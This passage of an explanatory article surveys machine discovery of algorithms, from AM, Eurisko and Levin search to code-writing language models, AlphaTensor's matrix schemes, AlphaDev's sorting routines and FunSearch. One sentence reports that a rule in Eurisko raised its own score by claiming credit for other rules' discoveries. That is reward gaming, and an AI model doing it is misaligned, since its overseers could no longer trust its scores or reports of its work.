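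A few of the results were algorithms. One sorted seven numbers with a fixed sequence of 16 comparisons, two fewer than in a 1962 patent, but Robert Floyd and Donald Knuth had already reached 16 in the 1960s. Another slightly improved on the best human work. The problem was to make a row of 149 cells, each holding 0 or 1, all settle on whichever value was in the majority at the start. Each cell's next value could depend only on its own current value and those of its three neighbours on either side. In 1996 David Andre, Forrest Bennett and Koza evolved a rule that succeeded about 82.3% of the time, against 82.2% for the best rule that people had written. It was a new procedure for a known problem, although people had defined the set of possible rules.

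### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's 1976 Stanford thesis described AM, a program that had no specification to meet. It started with about a hundred basic concepts from set theory and some 250 rules of thumb for modifying concepts and judging which were interesting. Lenat reported that it arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and that it conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. Mathematicians had known all of this for centuries, but Lenat had not entered it directly.

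AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs. One of them tested whether two lists were equal. It returned true if both lists were empty, or if their first elements were equal and the remaining lists were also equal. Deleting just the condition on the first elements turns the program into a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is a natural route to the idea of number.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, compared Lenat's account of AM with the evidence about how it actually worked. They found discrepancies and argued that some crucial steps depended on special-purpose code that the general description did not capture. On their reading, nobody could tell how much of the success came from the general rules and how much from Lenat's preparation.

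In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also from 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation of why AM succeeded at first and then stalled. Lisp was modelled on mathematical ideas, so small changes to short Lisp programs often produced meaningful mathematics. As the definitions grew longer, most changes produced nonsense, and AM ran out of discoveries. Lenat and Brown thus conceded much of the critics' point, since they attributed much of AM's success to the choice of representation.

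AM could not change its own rules of thumb. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could modify its own rules just as it modified other concepts. In 1981 and 1982 he used it to design fleets that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. He credited himself with about 60% of the first victory and Eurisko with 40%. Eurisko's scoring of rules went wrong when one rule rose in value by attaching its own name to discoveries that other rules had made. Lenat later concluded that such systems lacked general knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began the Cyc project to write that knowledge down.

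### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, published in 1953, to argue that automatic programming is impossible. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all such functions or for none.

No procedure can always tell whether a program sorts correctly. To prove this, take any program P and build a new program that first runs P and then sorts its own input by merge sort. The new program sorts correctly if and only if P eventually stops. A procedure that could always recognise correct sorting programs could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

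The theorem rules out a checker for counterexample-guided synthesis that gives a correct answer for every program. But a checker that fails on some programs can still prove others correct. A synthesizer can also restrict itself to programs it can verify, or construct the program and its proof together, as Green's did. STOKE's programs have no loops and work on a finite number of bits, so their equivalence is decidable, though checking it can be slow. Human programmers face the same limit when they check programs, yet they have invented many algorithms and proved them correct.

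### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that finds fast algorithms without any insight into the problem. It works whenever there is a quick way to check a proposed answer. To find the prime factors of a large number, for example, one can run every possible program side by side and check each output by multiplication. Levin's procedure gives shorter programs more time: a program of L bits receives a share of about 1/2^L. (The shares add up to at most one if no program is the beginning of another.)

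If some program of L bits finds and checks an answer in t steps, Levin's search finds an answer in at most about 2^L · t steps. The factor 2^L depends on the length of the program, not the size of the input, so the search's running time grows at the same rate as that of the best program for the problem, even if nobody has written that program.

The constant makes the method useless in practice. For a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, 2^L is about 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40,000 years to match a single step of that program. A fixed procedure can in principle reach any fast algorithm for a problem with checkable answers, so the obstacle to machine invention is the amount of computation the search requires. Smith's strategies, GOLEM's background rules and AM's Lisp definitions all reduced that amount by building in what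 people already knew.

Levin's search also applies to matrix multiplication. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a randomised test that checks a proposed product of two n by n matrices in about n² operations. With this test, Levin's search multiplies matrices in time that grows at a rate as close to n^ω as one likes, with a negligible chance of error. Computer scientists have thus had an essentially optimal method for decades without learning the value of ω from it.

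## Does a language model that writes code devise algorithms?

Language models also shorten the search by using what people already knew, but nobody has to enter that knowledge as rules. A model learns it from a very large collection of text, including published programs, textbooks and worked solutions to programming problems. Because an algorithm may already appear in that text, it is hard to tell whether the model found it or reproduced it.

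### Prediction and reward

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token in existing text more probable. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct one. For example, if the text so far is `s = s + a[i]*`, from the loop for the dot product, and the correct next token is `b`, the penalty is 4.6 if the model gives `b` a probability of 0.01 and 0.22 if it gives 0.8. To write a program, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

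Pre-training teaches a model to write code that resembles existing code, including its mistakes. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested models of up to 137 billion parameters, but only on short Python programs. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs and a computer runs them against tests.

In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training procedure turns each reward into a score by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The procedure then makes the tokens of the successful programs more probable and those of the failures less so. If all eight fail, every score is zero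 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Such training can therefore only strengthen approaches that the model already finds occasionally, though after many rounds the model may be very different from how it began.

Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, used 22,000 problems to specialise two of Nvidia's Nemotron models. On the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, training on worked solutions and then on rewards raised the smaller model's score from 130 to 291. Letting the model generate, evaluate and revise many solutions before submitting, with no further training, raised the score to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. This search accounted for more than half of the total gain.

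### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose somebody asks a language model for a program that finds the shortest route across a road map, and the model returns the algorithm Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. The model may have reproduced a copy from its training data, adapted a related method, or worked the algorithm out from the problem. The program could be the same in all three cases, so testing its output would not show how the model arrived at it.

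A program can pass its tests even if its algorithm is wrong. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The models' programs passed the functional tests in every sampled run, but they used a greedy rule that takes the items with the most value per unit of weight first. If the limit is 10 and there is one item of weight 6 and value 9 and two items of weight 5 and value 7 each, this rule takes the heaviest item and has no room for another, although the two lighter items would fit and are worth 14 together.

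### Problems nobody has published

Fresh contest problems are a better test, because the model cannot have seen their solutions. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams. The best human team solved 11. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the system's first answer was right for 11 problems, the hardest problem took nine submissions, and the company had not trained any model specifically for the contest. An official judge evaluated the submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, including one that no human team solved.

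The algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Tokyo, demands more thought and less coding. OpenAI's 2025 models weren't good enough to compete in it, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In July 2026 a system from OpenAI, which sponsored the event, solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system had no internet access and needed about three hours and several failed attempts to solve the fourth problem. The delay suggests that the system wasn't recalling a solution, since a model that remembered one would normally produce it early.

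A month later, Ginsburg ran the larger Nemotron model during IOI 2026 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human.

These systems were clearly doing more than copying. But contest setters need a working solution before the contest begins, so at best the system rediscovers an algorithm they already have. They also choose problems that a strong contestant might solve within hours, usually by combining known techniques in an unfamiliar way. As in the fourth case of the earlier grading, nobody specifies where to search, but a correct answer doesn't improve on known algorithms.

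Heuristic contests leave more room for invention. Their problems are too hard to solve exactly, so programs compete to find the best approximate answers, and the setters don't know the optimum. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the Japanese company's ALE-Agent came 21st among more than 1,000 entrants in May 2025. In December 2025, running on models from OpenAI and Google, ALE-Agent won a contest against 804 people. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, credits the win to a "virtual capacity" method, which values production equipment before the program has deployed it, and reports that the contest's designers had not anticipated it. The method may be a new heuristic, but the designers' failure to anticipate it is weaker evidence of novelty than its absence from the earlier literature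 would be.

### Changing the problem

Researchers can look for signs that a model has memorised public problems by comparing its results on older and newer ones. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) takes 1,000 data-science tasks from the question site Stack Overflow, 904 of them from before June 2024 and 96 from after. Pass rates averaged 3.5% lower on the newer tasks. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while that of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini rose from 62.1% to 63.5%. With only 96 newer tasks, chance can easily shift one model's rate by five points. The newer tasks are public too, so recent models may have trained on them. The comparison gives no sign of heavy memorisation, but it can't rule it out.

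Tests that predate a model's training data measure "combined retrieval and reasoning capabilities", according to *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026). To separate the two, Song and colleagues altered 300 known contest problems so that the original solution would fail. They kept 598 variants for which they could verify a new solution.

One example begins with the problem of adding up many stretches of a fixed list. The standard trick is to store running totals. For the list 4, 1, 5, 2 these are 4, 5, 10 and 12, so the second and third numbers add up to 10 − 4 = 6. The altered problem also lets the user change the numbers between queries, for instance by adding 3 to every number in some stretch. A single change can affect every running total, so 200,000 changes to a list of 200,000 numbers could take 40 billion steps. A "lazy segment tree" stores totals for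 the whole list, its halves, its quarters and so on. To add 3 throughout a block, the program updates the block's total and records the addition there instead of visiting each number. Each change or query then takes a number of steps proportional to log n, where n is the length of the list.

Five older models solved 85.1% of the original problems on the first attempt but only 53.6% of the variants. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was still 33.3 points, though that test used just 52 problems. Song and colleagues found that reusing the old algorithm and choosing one that was too slow were much more common errors than ordinary coding mistakes. When they gave GPT-4o the original problem as background, it reused the old algorithm more often.

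Part of the drop must have another cause, because the variants are often harder than the original problems as well as less familiar. A segment tree is harder to write than a list of running totals, even for someone who knows both. The failures also depend heavily on the prompt. Telling GPT-4o-mini to reason before writing code raised its success rate from 44.3% to 81.8%. Lazy segment trees are also a standard contest technique, so a model that succeeds on this variant has replaced one known algorithm with another.

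### Making a model forget

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove an algorithm from a language model and see whether the model could find it again. To remove it, they used reinforcement learning in which the model answered questions about the algorithm and earned a reward of 1 only if its answer was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave the model programming tasks that called for the algorithm, with time limits set accordingly. The model could run code, and after each failure it received a critique written by another copy of itself.

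The experiment covered 20 algorithms and three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Without hints, none of the three models recovered 9 of the 20 in any of 128 attempts per algorithm. The success rates of the largest, Gemma-4-12B, show how much the hints mattered:

| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum | 98.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
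| Dijkstra | Finds shortest routes | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finds a word in a text | 0% | 3.1% | 85.9% |
| Strassen | Multiplies matrices | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |

The step-by-step hints explain the algorithm in plain language, so the last column mostly measures whether the model can turn a description into code. Gemma usually could, but it had trouble finding the idea behind Strassen's method.

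Incomplete forgetting may have inflated some of the successes. Gemma's answers still showed knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm in about a quarter of the test questions, so memory may have contributed to its 88.3%. General damage to the models may have caused some of the failures. After Gemma had "forgotten" how to reverse the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in some data compression, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6%. Such damage is less likely to explain the failures on Strassen's method. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one of the smaller models, scored 81.3% in mathematics before the procedure and 81.1% after it, yet it never found the method without step-by-step help.

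Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to invent such algorithms. This is reasonable where the procedure did little other damage, but the limit applies only to these small models. Much larger models may do better, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to them.

A second experiment included somewhat larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The software left the parameters unchanged and blocked the tokens that spell an algorithm's name. Average success across four models fell by 23.2 percentage points. Success barely changed for Euclid's algorithm but fell sharply for harder ones. The name apparently helps a model retrieve the method, which would matter much less if the model derived the algorithm afresh each time.

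### Faster library functions

Contests and forgetting experiments test whether a model can produce algorithms that people already know. AlgoTune, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model can make existing code faster. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, domain experts contributed its 154 tasks, which include file compression, encryption and matrix factorisation. For each task, the model has a fixed budget to edit a program, time it and check its results. The benchmark then compares the fastest correct version with a reference implementation based on widely used libraries such as SciPy. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also use a program to score a language model's attempts, but they are designed to find new results.

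The overall score is the harmonic mean of the speedups, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/speedup. For speedups of 1, 1 and 10, that is 3/(1 + 1 + 0.1), or about 1.43, whereas the ordinary average is 4. The harmonic mean keeps a few very large speedups from dominating the score, which makes sense for measuring everyday usefulness. But it also means that discovering a much faster algorithm for one task would barely raise the score. A model that made one task a thousand times faster and left the other 153 unchanged would score about 1.007. Rewriting slow Python in a compiled language, without changing any algorithms, would score 2 if it doubled the speed of every task.

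The simpler pass mark in Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune*, a page with results for individual tasks, tells us even less about invention, because a program passes if it only matches the reference. Finding a new algorithm among the results would require reading the fast programs, checking whether their running times grow more slowly than the reference's, and searching the literature. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still debate how far language models can discover new algorithmic ideas beyond recombining what they have seen.

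### Half a million lines of translation

Bun is a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. He put the cost at about $165,000 and estimated that the same work would have taken three engineers a year. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic already ships the Rust version.

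Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model then translated 1,448 files. Two further copies looked for faults in each piece of code, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The copies divided these among themselves, then worked through Bun's existing tests. Those tests make more than a million checks on each operating system, and they needed no changes because they were already in TypeScript.

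None of this required a new algorithm. Sumner asked for Rust code that would look like a mechanical translation, with the same architecture and behaviour, so the Zig source already contained the methods the new program needed. The copies did some design work, such as splitting the code into about 100 packages, but the port as a whole belongs to the first of the five cases, translating a given algorithm. Sumner reports that the new version is 2% to 5% faster, mainly because the compiler can now optimise across the boundary between Rust and C++.

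The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's `assert` in Zig evaluates its expression in every version of the program, while Rust's `debug_assert!` removes the expression from the released version. One such expression added a file to the list that the development server reloads after a change, so for some projects automatic reloading worked in the developers' version but failed in the released one.

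## What did AlphaTensor and AlphaDev find?

Two earlier systems from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, searched for algorithms that nobody had yet, whereas the Bun port started from finished source code and contest systems solve problems whose setters already have a solution. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer individual multiplications, and AlphaDev (2023) looked for faster machine code for sorting a few numbers. Each played a single-player game in which the moves of a successful attempt formed an algorithm. Neither learned from existing programs or other text.

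### Matrix multiplication as a game

A scheme that multiplies matrices with r products is equivalent to a way of writing a particular table of 0s and 1s as a sum of r rank-one tensors. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such a sum into a game. It starts with the table for the chosen matrix size. In each move, the player picks three lists of coefficients, one each for the entries of A, B and the result, and subtracts the rank-one tensor they define. Once every cell is 0, the subtracted tensors add up to the original table, so the moves give a correct scheme with one product per move.

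For 2 by 2 matrices, the table starts with eight 1s. The schoolbook method removes one per move, so it needs eight moves. Strassen's method needs seven, but its first move increases the number of non-zero cells, whichever of its seven products is played first. For example, subtracting the tensor for M1, (A11 + A22)(B11 + B22), changes two cells from 1 to 0 and six from 0 to −1, so the number of non-zero cells rises from 8 to 12. A player who looked only one move ahead would therefore choose the schoolbook moves every time.

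The player loses one point per move, so the best game is the shortest. A player who reaches the move limit with a non-zero table gets a further penalty, based on an upper bound on the number of moves still needed. The main difficulty is the number of possible moves. For 4 by 4 matrices, each of the three lists has 16 coefficients, so even if every coefficient is 0 or 1, there are 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion, compared with a few hundred possible moves per turn in Go.

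AlphaTensor builds on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network takes in the current table and produces a sample of promising moves and an estimate of how the game will end. A tree search then tries sequences of these moves, favoring those that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. The estimate allows the search to accept a move like M1, which makes the table worse now but shortens the game. After each game, training adjusts the network's outputs towards the moves that the search preferred and the game's actual score.

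Building a tensor is much easier than decomposing it, so Fawzi and colleagues also added up random rank-one tensors to produce 5 million tensors with known solutions. They trained the network on these alongside its own games, which worked much better than training on either alone. A single network learned all matrix sizes up to 5 by 5 in about a week, with 1,600 copies of the player running on Google's AI chips.

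### Forty-seven products, if 1 + 1 = 0

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 47 products in arithmetic modulo 2. Two rounds of Strassen's method take 7 × 7 = 49, and nobody had improved on that since 1969. The scheme can be applied recursively to blocks of larger matrices, which gives an exponent of log 47 / log 4, or about 2.778, compared with Strassen's 2.807.

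Modulo 2, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose a scheme leaves an unwanted 2·A11·B12 in one entry of the result. The answer is then wrong for ordinary numbers, but modulo 2 the extra term is zero. A scheme with whole-number coefficients that works for ordinary numbers also works modulo 2, but the reverse isn't always true. Matrices modulo 2 are useful in cryptography and error-correcting codes, but the matrices in computer graphics or neural networks need ordinary arithmetic.

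Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, mathematicians in Linz, tested whether schemes of this kind could be adapted to work with ordinary numbers. Their method looks for new coefficients that agree with the old ones modulo 2 and also satisfy the equations modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on, until they can be converted to ordinary fractions or whole numbers. In *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022), they report trying this on more than 100,000 schemes with 47 products, all of which failed at the first step, modulo 4. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only equalled the 49 products of Strassen's method, and that record stood until AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 in 2025.

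AlphaTensor did set records in ordinary arithmetic for other sizes. It multiplied a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix with 76 products, where the previous best was 80. To compare this with Strassen's method, one can combine the scheme with two rotated versions of it to multiply 100 by 100 matrices with 76³ products. The exponent is about 2.82, slightly worse than Strassen's, so the scheme doesn't lead to a better method for large matrices.

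The researchers also rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed on a particular chip. For matrices with 8,192 rows, divided into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks, it found schemes that ran faster than two rounds of Strassen's method on an Nvidia graphics processor and on a Google chip. These schemes used as many products as Strassen's and more additions, but the compiler could combine the additions efficiently. A scheme tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

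One smaller result covers every size. In a skew-symmetric matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the negative of the entry in row j and column i. AlphaTensor found schemes for multiplying such a matrix by a list of n numbers, for n from 3 to 6. Fawzi and colleagues recognised a pattern in them, extended it to all n and proved it correct. The saving comes from products that serve two rows at once:

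```
row i needs    a_ij · b_j  =  a_ij · (b_j − b_i)  +  a_ij · b_i
row j needs   −a_ij · b_i  =  a_ij · (b_j − b_i)  −  a_ij · b_j
```

Rows i and j both use the product a_ij · (b_j − b_i). The leftover terms in row i share the factor b_i, and those in row j share b_j, so each row needs only one more product. This takes n(n − 1)/2 + n products in total, and the published algorithm uses one fewer. For n = 1,000, it uses 500,499 products, about half as many as earlier methods.

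The 47-product scheme belongs to the third of the five cases, a better instance inside a space that people defined. People supplied the tensor, the permitted coefficients, the score and Strassen's recursion. The scheme's exponent is also well above the galactic record of about 2.372 at the time. The skew-symmetric algorithm comes closer to the fourth case, a better algorithm for a known problem, but the machine found only four examples, and people generalized them into a procedure.

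### Random walks without learning

Kauers and Moosbauer improved on one of AlphaTensor's results in the month AlphaTensor appeared. Their note was *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022), named after the initials of the 13 DeepMind researchers. AlphaTensor had cut the number of products used to multiply 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96, and the note gave a scheme with 95. It also gave a 47-product scheme for 4 by 4 matrices that differed from AlphaTensor's.

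Their method uses no neural network. It starts from a correct scheme and makes small changes that keep it correct. The basic change, a flip, needs two products with a common factor x:

| | Product | What happens to it | Product | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | x·y | Added to P | x·z | Added to Q |
| After | x·(y + z) | Added to P | x·z | Added to Q, subtracted from P |

P still receives x·y, because x·(y + z) − x·z = x·y, and Q still receives x·z. A flip leaves the number of products unchanged, but after many flips two products may share a factor and also go to the same result entries. The program can then save a product by merging them, since x·y + x·z = x·(y + z). Kauers and Moosbauer picture the schemes as points in a graph, connected by flips and mergers, and the program takes a random walk through it.

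For 2 by 2 matrices, eight steps lead from the schoolbook method to Strassen's. For 3 by 3 matrices, more than 95% of the walks reached 23 products, the record since 1976, within ten million steps, but none reached 22. For 4 by 4 matrices, walks that started from the schoolbook method's 64 products reached 47. Fawzi and colleagues had written that they knew of no previous approach that could handle this size, but a simple alternative to reinforcement learning did so within weeks.

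The 5 by 5 result is more favorable to AlphaTensor. Random walks from the schoolbook method reached 97 products at best, while a walk from AlphaTensor's 96-product scheme found one with 95 in seconds. The learned search had reached a part of the graph that the random walks had missed. But for a 4 by 4 matrix times a 4 by 5 matrix, walks from the schoolbook method reached 60 products modulo 2, compared with AlphaTensor's 63.

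Other researchers soon improved the walk. Yamato Arai, Yuma Ichikawa and Koji Hukushima let it add a product occasionally so that it could escape from dead ends. Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted it to symmetric schemes, which leaves far fewer to search. The records modulo 2 now stand as follows:

| Size | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor, 2022 | Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022 | Record in September 2026 |
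|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 49 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 5 by 5 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 93 |

Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) report the latest figures in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂*. They also lowered the record for 7 by 7 matrices from 248 products to 245. Their program takes over a billion steps per second on one graphics processor. Starting from the schoolbook method, it found a 47-product scheme in all ten test runs, after 40 seconds on average. The times aren't directly comparable because AlphaTensor's week of training covered many sizes and used older hardware, but finding a 47-product scheme no longer requires a large laboratory's resources.

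But nobody has found a 46-product scheme, and the newer records for larger matrices don't improve the exponent. Using 93 products for size 5 and 245 for size 7 gives exponents of about 2.82 and 2.83. Both are worse than Strassen's exponent, which AlphaTensor's 2.778 improves on.

Much of the work on ordinary arithmetic now uses flip graphs too. Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, combined them with a way of building large schemes from small ones and improved the record for 207 of 680 matrix formats. Perminov objects that schemes from AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve often contain large whole numbers, fractions or complex numbers, which require extra operations. AlphaTensor's schemes contain only whole numbers, so the objection about fractions and complex numbers can't apply to them.

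For 3 by 3 matrices, AlphaTensor and later searches have only matched the old record of 23 products. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) presents a large collection of schemes with 23 products. Much of the recent work it cites has instead reduced the number of additions, from 60 to 52.

### One instruction fewer for three numbers

Sorting functions in software libraries usually split a long list into shorter and shorter pieces. When a piece has only three, four or five elements, they call a special routine for that length, so these routines run extremely often. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used AlphaDev to look for better versions.

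AlphaDev uses the same kind of tree search as AlphaTensor, but each move adds one assembly instruction to a program, such as one that compares two numbers or copies a number only if the last comparison had a certain result. After each move, the system runs the unfinished program on test inputs. The network uses the instructions so far and the resulting contents of the processor's registers and memory to estimate which instruction to add next.

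The reward combines correctness, measured by comparing the program's outputs with the sorted lists, and latency, the time the program takes to run. For programs without branches, where the processor executes every instruction in order, length is a good substitute for latency. For programs with branches, the researchers measured latency on real machines. A separate output of the network predicted latency during the search, so they had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs.

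Correctness is easy to prove at this size. If a program only compares and copies numbers, its behavior depends on their order and not on their values. Three numbers can be ordered in only 13 ways, including ties, so 13 tests are enough.

For three numbers, AlphaDev found a program with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version the researchers used for comparison. For four numbers it matched the human version's 28, and for five its program had 42 instructions instead of 46. The saving for three numbers comes at the end of the program. Suppose the numbers are A, B and C, and an earlier step has already arranged B and C so that B ≤ C. The first place in the output still holds A.

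| Step | Older program | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Find m, the smaller of A and C, and put the larger in the last place | Yes | Yes |
| Copy m into the first place | Yes | Omitted |
| If B ≤ m, put B in the first place and m in the middle; otherwise put B in the middle | Yes | Yes |

If B ≤ m, B replaces whatever is in the first place, so the copy was unnecessary. If B is larger than m, then m can't be C, because B ≤ C. So m is A, which is already in the first place. For example, if A = 5, B = 2 and C = 7, then m is 5 and B replaces A. If A is 1 instead, m is 1 and A stays where it is. The older program uses an instruction to handle a case that the earlier step has ruled out.

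Mankowitz and colleagues then showed by exhaustive search that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. The search covered only programs that used a subset of the processor's instructions and followed some rules about how to use them. It took more than three days and had to account for roughly 10³² programs.

### What the C++ library gained

The researchers translated AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five elements back into C++. The LLVM project, which develops widely used compilers, merged them into libc++, its standard C++ library. Mankowitz and colleagues describe this as the first change to these routines in more than a decade. They measured speed-ups of up to 70% for lists of five elements and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. The gain is smaller for long lists because most of the sorting time goes to splitting the list and moving numbers, which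 the new routines don't affect.

Having fewer instructions explains little of the 70% speed-up. The five-element routine added to the library has 43 instructions, only three fewer than the human benchmark. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the speed-up to both the shortened step and the absence of branches. At a branch, the processor has to predict which way the program will go, and it loses time when the prediction is wrong. But the human benchmarks had no branches either. They were sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that programmers had known for decades, and the library could have adopted them without AlphaDev.

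Tests in other sorting programs gave mixed results. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025), a version of quicksort with AlphaDev's routines for three to eight elements ran about 1.25 times as fast on 10,000 random numbers, and the advantage shrank on longer lists. Using only the routines for three to five elements, or only those for six to eight, made hardly any difference on random numbers. Some combinations were about 1.5 times as fast on lists already in order.

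### The dispute over the sorting routines

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) challenged the claim that AlphaDev's three-element routine was faster than the best human work, presenting a straightforward C++ function for the same task. With the test's overhead subtracted, AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer than this function with one compiler and 24% longer with another. These figures come from single runs on an online service, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Newer compilers turn the function into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine has, so the shortest program isn't necessarily the fastest.

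The word "shorter" in the title need not conflict with DeepMind's proof that 17 is the minimum. The proof excluded many instructions and set other limits, such as allowing a program to read each memory location only once. A program outside these limits could be shorter.

The best evidence that older search methods could match AlphaDev comes from Mankowitz and colleagues, who adapted STOKE's random search to sorting and gave it at least as much computing power as AlphaDev. The search failed to find the shortest routines when it started from an empty program, but when it started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on sorting three, four and five numbers and needed less computation. Such human programs were available, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for these results.

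The researchers reply that AlphaDev started from nothing and did better on harder tasks. One such task was sorting lists of up to four numbers, which requires branches. The human version checks the list's length and calls a separate sorting network for each length. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three numbers and, if there is a fourth, inserts it in its place among them. It ran about 5% faster than the human version, and random search couldn't match it even with a good starting program. The researchers call it a fundamentally different algorithm, although insertion sort also works by inserting a number into a sorted list. AlphaDev's largest speedup was outside sorting, in a routine for decoding numbers in one of Google's data formats that was about three times as fast as the human benchmark.

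Each sorting routine handles only a few elements, and a library that uses them still sorts long lists by the same known method. Like the 47-product scheme, the routines are better algorithms found within a search space that people defined. DeepMind also had to design a game and a specialised network for each kind of problem. Its later systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, avoid this by using a language model to write and revise ordinary program code, so they can work on any problem for which someone can write an evaluator.

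## What do language models find when a program scores their attempts?

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) are forms of genetic programming in which a language model proposes the changes. Random changes mostly break a program, but the changes a language model proposes are usually sensible code and can draw on information about the problem from its training data.

### The loop

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the usual loop in five stages. The system picks a parent program from its database, favouring high scores. It puts the parent's code into a prompt with a description of the problem. The model proposes a change, the evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the database stores it with its score. The system repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Many systems also divide the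 population into "islands" that develop separately and occasionally exchange their best programs, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole population.

People supply the problem, the starting program and the evaluator. In FunSearch they also wrote most of the final program, and the model wrote a single function.

### A cap set with 512 members

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of rows of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three rows form a line. Three different rows form a line if, in every position, their entries are all equal or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n. For n = 4, the rows correspond to the cards in the game Set, and the largest collection without a matching triple has 20 cards. For n = 8, there are 6,561 possible rows, and the size of the largest cap set is unknown.

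Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind wrote a program that builds a cap set one row at a time. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
def build(n):
    chosen = []
    for row in sorted(all_rows(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
        if not makes_line(row, chosen):
            chosen.append(row)
    return chosen
```

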